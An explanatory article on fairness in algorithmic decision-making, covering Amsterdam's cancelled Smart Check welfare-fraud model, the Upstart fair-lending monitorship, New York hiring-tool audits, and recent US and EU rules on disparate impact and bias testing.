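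The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) reaches the same measure through a decision tree borrowed from the University of Chicago. The choice of measure depends on whether the user cares about who is selected or who suffers errors, whether the labels are trustworthy, and whether the intervention punishes or helps people. For a punitive system, the user then chooses whose risk to equalise: everyone in the group (false positive share), the people flagged (false discovery rate) or the people who shouldn't be flagged (false positive rate).

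The false positive share is also more practical because the city needs only the number of wrong flags and the size of the group to calculate it. To calculate a false positive rate, the city would need to know how many of the people it didn't flag were in the clear, and it could find out only by investigating some of them.

One weakness of the false positive share is that equalizing it leaves people who did nothing wrong with unequal chances of being flagged when base rates differ. If the shares had been equal in the data above, non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have been 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as their Dutch counterparts, because people with nothing to investigate make up 40% of the non-Dutch group and 53% of the Dutch group. This hardly matters among ordinary applicants, where base rates of, say, 8% and 6% would give a ratio of only 1.02.

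The handbook recommends a different approach when labels are untrustworthy, but adds that most datasets' labels can be trusted. By the city's own account, Smart Check's labels were subjective, so every error measure in the table depends on the judgement of the staff who assigned those labels. The handbook also gives the wrong formula for equalised odds. A developer who followed it would have calculated the positive predictive value, a measure that conflicts with equalised odds.

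### Correcting one gap

The city next ran the model on real applications submitted between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

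The city made the same comparison for its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction, and were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To fix this, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. The reweighting did not correct for other traits, and men remained as likely as before to be wrongly flagged.

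As a side effect, reweighting substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the new model substantially increased that difference too. After the story appeared, the city said its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

Lighthouse Reports treats both effects as unavoidable, saying it is mathematically guaranteed that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". But the theorem only prevents certain gaps from all being zero at the same time, and they can still all shrink.

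The table below shows two hypothetical changes to the first model, with the base rates kept at 60% and 47%. The first change removes enough non-Dutch flags to equalise the false positive shares, assuming half of those flags were wrong. The second uses a better model, with a true positive rate and a positive predictive value of 80% in both groups. Each number is the non-Dutch figure minus the Dutch one, in percentage points.

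| Measure | First model | Fewer non-Dutch flags | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 10.5 | 12.7 |
| False discovery rate | −6.3 | −9.2 | 0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 8.1 | 11.9 |

The middle column resembles what happened in Amsterdam. Dropping the weakest flags makes the remaining flags on non-Dutch applicants more reliable, which widens the gap in false discovery rates, but the other three gaps narrow. With the more accurate model, all four narrow. Lighthouse is right that Amsterdam made one measure worse by improving another, but the city's choice of repair caused this.

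The theorem is even less relevant to the result for parents, because it concerns different measures for the same two groups, and this was one measure applied to a different pair of groups. Reweighting by nationality changed how the model used its inputs, and the new pattern happened to be worse for parents. If the city had checked for this, it could have tried including parenthood in the weights.

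Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model fair to migrants overall may still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. A city can test more combinations of traits, but the groups get smaller with each added trait, and soon the city can't tell a real gap from a chance one.

### The live pilot

The results looked good enough to continue. In internal tests, the reweighted model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look. From June to August 2023 (Lighthouse Reports' dates), the city used the model to screen all incoming applications, nearly 1,600, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

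The bias came back in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, the same groups that caseworkers had been more likely to investigate wrongly. The number of investigations rose, though the purpose had been to reduce it, and a flag was hardly more likely to be right than under the old process.

The City of Amsterdam's own project summary is milder, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account of performance is better supported because it uses the city's own counts, while the summary gives no figures. Neither comparison is fully reliable, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening and nobody could compare the two on the same applications. The city also failed to reproduce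 some of its own earlier data when it reran the analysis for the journalists.

The two accounts of bias may both be right, because the pilot could show a reversal without establishing that the model would keep treating women worse. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, which is 22% more. The gap is 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three points, so chance could explain it. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same 22% relative gap would be too large to attribute to chance.

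### What went wrong in the pilot

The theorem doesn't explain the reversal, because the city was tracking only one measure, false positive share. The weights had closed the gap on earlier data but not on new applicants.

The extra investigations have a more ordinary explanation. Lighthouse thinks that the threshold was too low, because the training data contained far more true cases than real life does. A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the scores were accurate on training data in which half the cases deserved investigation, but only 7% of live applications do. If nothing else about the two kinds of case has changed, then

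live odds = training odds × (7/93) ÷ (50/50).

At the threshold score of 0.56, the odds that an investigation would find something are 1.27 in the training data but about 0.096 in live use, or a 9% chance. To keep the chance at 56%, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94.

Raising the threshold would have been easy and would have reduced the number of investigations, but the model would have missed more true cases. The mismatch can't fully explain the decline in performance, because the model did better in the trial on earlier applications, which also used real cases. Lighthouse Reports concedes that the cause of the decline is hard to identify.

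The reversed bias is even harder to explain. The 2023 applicants may have differed from earlier ones, making a correction fitted to the old data too strong. Staff may have judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences. Part of the gap may have been chance. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing and refining, which might have shown which of these explanations were right.

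Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

Nobody had defined how certain the city needed to be that it had ruled out bias, and no model or caseworker could meet a standard of complete certainty. According to the handbook, there is no accepted way to decide how large a gap is tolerable. In October 2023, Amsterdam's executive sent the city's audit office a letter, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), in which it agreed to discuss with the council how far it could and should rule out bias. It promised proposals for the first half of 2024, and the alderman ended the pilot about seven weeks after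 the letter.

### What welfare recipients objected to

The people Smart Check would screen had opposed it before the first test. In late 2021 the developers presented the model to Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It considered the use of age as a risk factor for fraud discriminatory, and objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

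The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project. De Koning thought the council would never have approved it, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. That explanation doesn't fully answer the point about proportion. If 3% of applications were fraudulent, the pilot's 1,600 would have included about 48 such cases. Whether finding them justifies scoring every applicant doesn't depend on how evenly the model's errors fall across groups. The city's best answer is that caseworkers already read every application, so the model should be compared with their screening, not with no screening. More applications also probably contain errors worth investigating than involve fraud.

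Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, wanted to know whether the model would help or hurt her. She and other advocates thought the city should deal with benefits that lag behind the cost of living and rules that make recipients document every change in their lives. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Elected members of the city council had little chance to raise such questions because they learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

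### Is statistical fairness the wrong test?

These objections resemble a broader argument by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, including the organisation, its staff and the people it judges, and that the word does not apply to an algorithm alone.

He argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, readers could still object to jailing people for crimes they have not committed. In hiring, vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, they have never allowed an independent audit of whether the tools predict job performance. One tool gave the same video interview a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate.

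An algorithm's statistics may also be a poor guide to its effects on people. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black ones. According to research that Narayanan cites, this happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Within the same county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release.

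Narayanan wants more attention to explanations, appeals and other ways for a person to contest a decision. Welfare fraud systems have been especially likely to lack these, and he gives the Dutch childcare scandal as an example. Organisations resist offering these options because they require staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. His proposal therefore also conflicts with efficiency, and he says it is not obvious how best to resolve this. He also thinks democratic politics should decide how much disparity to accept, since scholars can produce a fairness definition to support almost any answer.

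Van der Vliet could not have learned from equal false positive shares whether the model would help her. Amsterdam could not have learned from them whether finding one real problem justified investigating ten people who had none. Narayanan recommends studying such thresholds directly. He cites a survey that asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail, to find out how dangerous a defendant must be before detention is justified. Amsterdam could have asked its residents a similar question about home visits and wrongly paid benefits.

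But appeals would not have solved Amsterdam's problem. The main harm of a false positive was the investigation itself, and by the time an applicant can appeal, officials may already have read her bank statements and visited her home. She also can't tell from her own case that the model flags people like her twice as often as others. And appeals may favour those best able to make them, as property tax appeals did in the United States.

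The city used group statistics to discover the first model's bias, its caseworkers' bias and the reversal in the pilot. Narayanan accepts this use. He argues that fairness measures can warn that a whole system may be discriminating, but that nobody should treat them as constraints to satisfy. This position is more defensible than his title suggests. If the city uses a model to choose whom to investigate, the distribution of the model's errors across groups is part of how fairly the city treats people, though far from all of it.

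Amsterdam used its fairness measure as a constraint, both when it reweighted the data and when it cancelled the project. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping was also a decision, because it returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why the city held the model to a higher standard than its staff, whose bias it never tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times as of June 2025.

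## How discrimination law weighs accuracy against unequal results

Amsterdam ended its pilot without deciding how large a gap between groups it could accept. US courts and regulators judge such gaps using a procedure they developed for job tests and lending rules long before machine learning. An organisation has to justify the gap rather than keep it below a set maximum, and it may still lose if a fairer option would have served its purpose about as well.

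### Two kinds of discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, such as when a lender demands a higher credit score from women. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens a protected group disproportionately and without enough justification, whatever the organisation intended. For example, a lender that refuses all small mortgages may cause disparate impact if the people who need them mostly live in minority neighbourhoods.

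The rules against disparate treatment and disparate impact can conflict. Separate thresholds for each group are often the most efficient way to close a gap in outcomes, but they treat people differently by group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex. A lender that used them would generally violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main federal law against discrimination in lending. A developer who leaves out race and applies one threshold avoids that problem, but may produce a gap large enough to support a disparate impact claim.

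The remaining option is to change the model itself and then apply it to everyone alike. The developer can use people's race to test candidate models, but the finished model can't use it to make decisions. It also can't use a close proxy, which lawyers usually define as a variable that predicts an outcome solely or largely because it correlates with a protected trait. A postcode that predicts repayment mainly for other reasons is not a close proxy, though it may still widen the gap in results between groups. The law is less clear about models that learn hidden group thresholds from a fairness penalty, as Wilms and Heitz described.

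### The three-step test

A disparate impact case usually has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that the rule causes a disproportionate burden on a protected group.
2. The organisation shows that the rule serves a legitimate business need.
3. The person suing shows that a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need.

Step 1 often relies on the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of a comparison group. If a lender approves 50% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.84. Under the "four-fifths rule," a rule of thumb from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, a ratio below 0.80 deserves scrutiny. This lender would pass, but it would fail the 0.90 threshold that many lenders use in their internal checks. The ratio measures departures from demographic parity,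 but a low ratio is only a reason to investigate further.

At step 2, a lender can usually justify a model by showing that it predicts default. Accuracy also matters at step 3, because an alternative that predicts much worse doesn't meet the same need. An accurate model with a large disparity can therefore be legal if no fairer alternative meets that need. Courts have never settled exactly how much less accurate an alternative can be.

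### The Upstart monitorship

That question divided the participants in an unusually open examination of a commercial lending model. Upstart runs an online platform that uses machine learning to approve and price personal loans funded by banks and investors. Its model uses education data as well as ordinary credit records. In early 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that Upstart charged people more if they had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed this.

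In December 2020 Upstart joined the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, in appointing the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Their agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020) called for less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain" the model's predictiveness, but didn't define "maintain". Upstart was already testing for disparities because the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, had made testing a condition of a letter promising not to take certain enforcement action.

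Before the monitor, Relman Colfax, began testing, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority group. If graduates of one of these colleges earned 10% more than the average for such colleges, Upstart now treated the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. The adjustment uses a college's racial make-up but not the applicant's race. Relman Colfax did not test whether the adjustment changed the results.

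The monitor tested separately for the two kinds of discrimination. It found no sign that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin or sex. Some inputs could predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, but their usefulness didn't appear to come mainly from predicting age. The test could not rule out proxies that the model built by combining inputs.

The results for disparate impact were worse. In data from early 2021, the monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants and for women, but only the ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.90. The same was true in data from early 2022, when only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. The reports don't publish the exact ratios, and the monitor had to estimate race from surnames and addresses. Upstart replied that such disparities were an industry-wide problem caused by decades of racial inequity, according to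 National Mortgage News' *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

The monitor assumed that predicting default and early repayment was a legitimate need, since both affect what a loan earns. It then searched for alternative models by dropping combinations of inputs and adjusting the training settings. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) describes two of these models in detail. Upstart keeps its error measure secret, but lower values are better.

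| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart would have earned more, because it collects a fee for each accepted loan, while its partners would have borne the loss. But the profit estimates depend on Upstart's existing model being exactly right, and the monitor had evidence that the model predicted too many defaults. Some of the extra borrowers may therefore have been less likely to default than the model predicted.

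Lending to people who can't repay would also harm the borrowers. Model 2 identified defaulters about as well as the existing model, so its extra error apparently came from predicting early repayment. Model 4 missed more defaulters but wrongly labelled fewer reliable borrowers as likely to default.

The monitor concluded that it would probably have recommended Model 2. But Upstart had updated its own model by then, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future versions. Upstart objected that the method would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. It argued that its business depended on offering the most accurate predictions possible, and that investors would take their money elsewhere if loans underperformed.

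### How close an alternative has to come

The monitor and Upstart both accepted that any measurement of a model's error is uncertain. The monitor estimated how much the existing model's average error might vary by chance, and accepted any fairer model whose average error fell within that range. For Upstart's model the range was 10 points either way, so Model 2 qualified and Model 4 did not. Upstart instead compared the two models on the same data and measured the uncertainty in the difference between their errors.

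The methods can disagree. In an invented example, a lender tests its current model and a fairer one on the same five sets of past loans.

| Set of loans | Current model's error | Fairer model's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 484 | 4 |
| 2 | 490 | 495 | 5 |
| 3 | 500 | 506 | 6 |
| 4 | 510 | 514 | 4 |
| 5 | 520 | 526 | 6 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

The current model's results have a standard deviation of 15.8, so the standard error of their average is 15.8 ÷ √5, or about 7. The monitor would accept any average between 493 and 507, so the fairer model passes with 505. Upstart's method instead uses the standard error of the difference between the models, which is only about 0.4 because the same sets of loans are hard for both. Under that method, the fairer model is clearly worse and the lender can reject it.

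Upstart's method is better for telling which model is more accurate. But the monitor's main point was that a real difference can still be too small to matter. In a trial with a simplified version of the model, a fairer alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period as the training data but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. It did better than the original on two of the five sets of later loans. The monitor treated these results cautiously, partly because it had used some of the later data to choose which inputs to drop.

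The monitor's range is still a poor measure of what matters to a lender. With four times as many sets of loans and the same spread, the standard error in the example would fall to about 3.5 and the fairer model would fail, even though its effect on the lender's profits would be the same. Upstart also normally updated its model only if the new one reduced error by at least one point. By that standard, 4.8 points was a meaningful difference.

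A lender could avoid this by deciding in advance how much extra error it can tolerate, based on profits and on what it accepts elsewhere, and then using the direct comparison to check whether the alternative stays within that limit. In the example, the true difference is almost certainly between 4 and 6 points, so the fairer model passes with a limit of 8 and fails with a limit of 3. Some lenders already do something similar. They don't reject a fairer model for a 5% drop in performance if they wouldn't rebuild a model for a drop of that size.

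The legal wording supports neither side completely. Under the official guidance to ECOA's regulations at the time, a practice could be illegal if the need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means. Bank examiners' guidance referred to an "approximately equally effective" alternative. Some courts have required an "equally effective" alternative, though one explained that this meant comparable rather than identical. The monitor knew of no decision on a case like Upstart's and accepted that a court might side with the company.

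Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, never agreed. In its last report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the monitor warned that lenders will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model if they insist that it perform as well as the original. Training selects the original for its score on one measure, so alternatives usually score worse on it. Even an elaborate testing programme could then become "window-dressing".

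Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations. It agreed to test each new version for disparities and to search for alternatives whenever a ratio fell below 0.90. It also said that its own approach could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this. After more than three years, the public record shows better procedures but does not confirm that the gap for Black applicants has narrowed.

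### A duty to search

The monitor could search for alternatives only because Upstart gave it access. Someone refused a loan normally has neither the data nor the model, but must prove at step 3 that a better model exists. Emily Black and her co-authors proposed a remedy in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*.

Their argument starts from model multiplicity. When a model has a disparate impact, a fairer and equally accurate alternative will often be available. A developer who could have found that alternative with reasonable effort can hardly call the more discriminatory model necessary. They therefore want a defendant to show, as part of its justification at step 2, that it made a reasonable search for a fairer alternative before using the model. They also want new rules on algorithms to require such searches during development.

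One objection is that this shifts a burden Congress placed on the person suing. Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, requires that person to demonstrate the alternative. A court could still treat a failure to search for one as evidence that a model wasn't necessary, but a general duty to search would probably need new legislation or a considerable change in how judges read the existing law.

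A more basic objection is that choosing a model because it helps one racial group is itself disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that discarded the results of a promotion exam because White candidates had done better. Supporters of a duty to search reply that the city took results away from people who had already sat the exam, whereas a developer chooses a model before anyone has a result, and every applicant then faces the same rule. The distinction is sensible, but it may not satisfy a court that objects to any racial motive in choosing the rule.

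Others worry that a search could go on indefinitely, but the stopping rule of Hays and colleagues largely addresses this. Upstart is a harder case because the alternatives that the monitor considered most promising were somewhat less accurate, at least by Upstart's measure. A duty to adopt only equally accurate models might therefore have changed nothing at Upstart, and a duty to accept small losses in accuracy would require someone to define "small". Still, a required search would have produced the information in the table of models, and a regulator or court could then have judged whether 4.8 points mattered.

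### What hiring audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

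The audit therefore covers only the first step of the legal test. An employer can comply without knowing whether the tool predicts job performance or whether a fairer one exists. The city also sets no ratio below which the employer must stop using the tool. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a study of the law's first months found that job seekers couldn't be expected to find or use the published results.

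An audit may also miss large disparities if it combines data from different jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each of two jobs. For one job, a tool recommends 60% of the White applicants and 30% of the Black applicants. For the other job, the percentages are reversed. Overall, the tool recommends 45% of each group, so the ratio of the lower rate to the higher rate is 1, even though it is 0.5 for each job.

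Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found a less extreme version of this in real data. They obtained 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers that the vendor pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database by how they played. The model recommended applicants who played more like the employees.

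Across all positions, the results looked acceptable:

| Group | Recommended | Ratio to White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 |

The researchers then checked each position separately, counting it as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.80 and chance was an unlikely explanation. About 11% of the positions with enough data had adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. About 5% had adverse impact against Asian applicants, and these received 15% of all applications from Asian people. In the positions with adverse impact against Black applicants, the models recommended Black applicants about 29 percentage points less often, on average, than the most favoured group.

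Checking each position separately is closer to what the law requires, since federal guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job, whereas the city's published example appears to pool data from several employers. But checking each position needs much more data. Only about 40% of applicants had stated their race, and more than half of the positions had too few known Black applicants to test.

The findings do not prove that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether the models picked good employees, or whether pymetrics could have built fairer ones at a similar cost. The company says it tries to remove bias from every model. The gaps may have appeared later because real applicants differed from the people in the training data. If so, that would be a reason to repeat audits after a tool goes into use.

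The study also found a harm that neither disparate treatment nor disparate impact covers. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten, more than chance would predict. Some employers shared a model, and even separate models used the same stored game results. An applicant whom every model rejects because of how they played the games has no discrimination claim unless the rejections are connected to a protected trait.

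Courts are still deciding when the vendor of a hiring tool is responsible for its results. In June 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco was considering in *Mobley v. Workday* whether the software company Workday could be liable under California law for how its tools screen applicants, according to HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

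The Trump administration has spent much of 2025 and 2026 trying to end disparate impact liability. A 2025 executive order directed agencies away from it. The change that most directly affects lending models is the CFPB's new ECOA rule, in force since July 21, 2026, which removes disparate impact from the regulations. The CFPB had already stopped using the doctrine in its supervision and enforcement (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026).

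The CFPB argues that ECOA's text doesn't mention disparate impact or contain the kind of language that has supported it in other laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other organisations, including BLDS, a statistics firm that worked for the Upstart monitor, are challenging the revised rule in court. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and that both sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027.

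In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, the office proposed three changes to the test. An employer would have to show only that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid purpose. The person suing would need stronger proof that the practice itself caused the disparity, and would have to identify an alternative that is "equally effective". A strict reading of that last requirement would favour Upstart's position over the monitor's if it were applied to lending.

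In October the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its disparate impact guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported that the Federal Trade Commission had given up such cases in August. The health department has removed the doctrine from its rules against racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including hospitals, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). The transportation and education departments made similar changes in June and July.

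The administration mainly argues that the doctrine pushes organisations to make decisions by race, since the easiest way to avoid a claim is to equalise outcomes across racial groups. This is a real risk if organisations fear any disparity. But disparities with a good justification are allowed under the three-step test, and Upstart did not equalise its approval rates even under outside scrutiny. Without the doctrine, a lender could keep a model that rejects far more Black applicants even if an equally accurate one would not, as long as nobody could prove intent to discriminate.

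Agencies can change their own rules and choose which cases to bring, but they cannot repeal a statute. Title VII has expressly allowed disparate impact claims since 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them too. Workers, tenants and mortgage applicants can therefore still sue under those laws. People seeking personal loans like those Upstart arranges are in a weaker position, because they depend mainly on ECOA and state law.

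Some states intend to act where federal enforcement has receded. On September 17, 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, issued the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They stated that disparate impact remains enforceable and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite civil rights laws. The guidance covers lending, housing, employment, education and health care, according to NFHA (2026). It creates no new obligations, and each attorney general's enforcement powers depend on the state's own laws. A national lender that stops looking for fairer models may now face little federal risk but may still be sued by a state.

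### Bias testing under the EU AI Act

European law draws a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive, a neutral practice that disadvantages people of a particular ethnic origin is illegal unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. An organisation may struggle to show that a model is necessary if a fairer one would achieve the same aim.

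The EU AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classifies most AI systems for hiring, consumer credit scoring and deciding eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Under Article 10, providers of these systems must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to prohibited discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy. It doesn't specify a fairness measure, a maximum gap in results between groups, or how much accuracy a provider should give up to narrow that gap.

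Article 10 also addresses the shortage of data on which groups people belong to. EU privacy law normally restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. The Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must limit access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex, age and nationality are not among the specially protected categories, so Amsterdam could compare nationalities without this exception, though comparing ethnic groups would have been harder.

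These duties were to start on August 2, 2026, the date that Bommasani and colleagues give. But in May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Existing discrimination and privacy laws apply in the meantime.

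The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18283, on concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems. If they complete it and the European Commission formally recognises it, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the parts of the Act the standard covers. Until then, a developer has to decide which groups to compare and which errors to measure, and be ready to defend those choices to a regulator.
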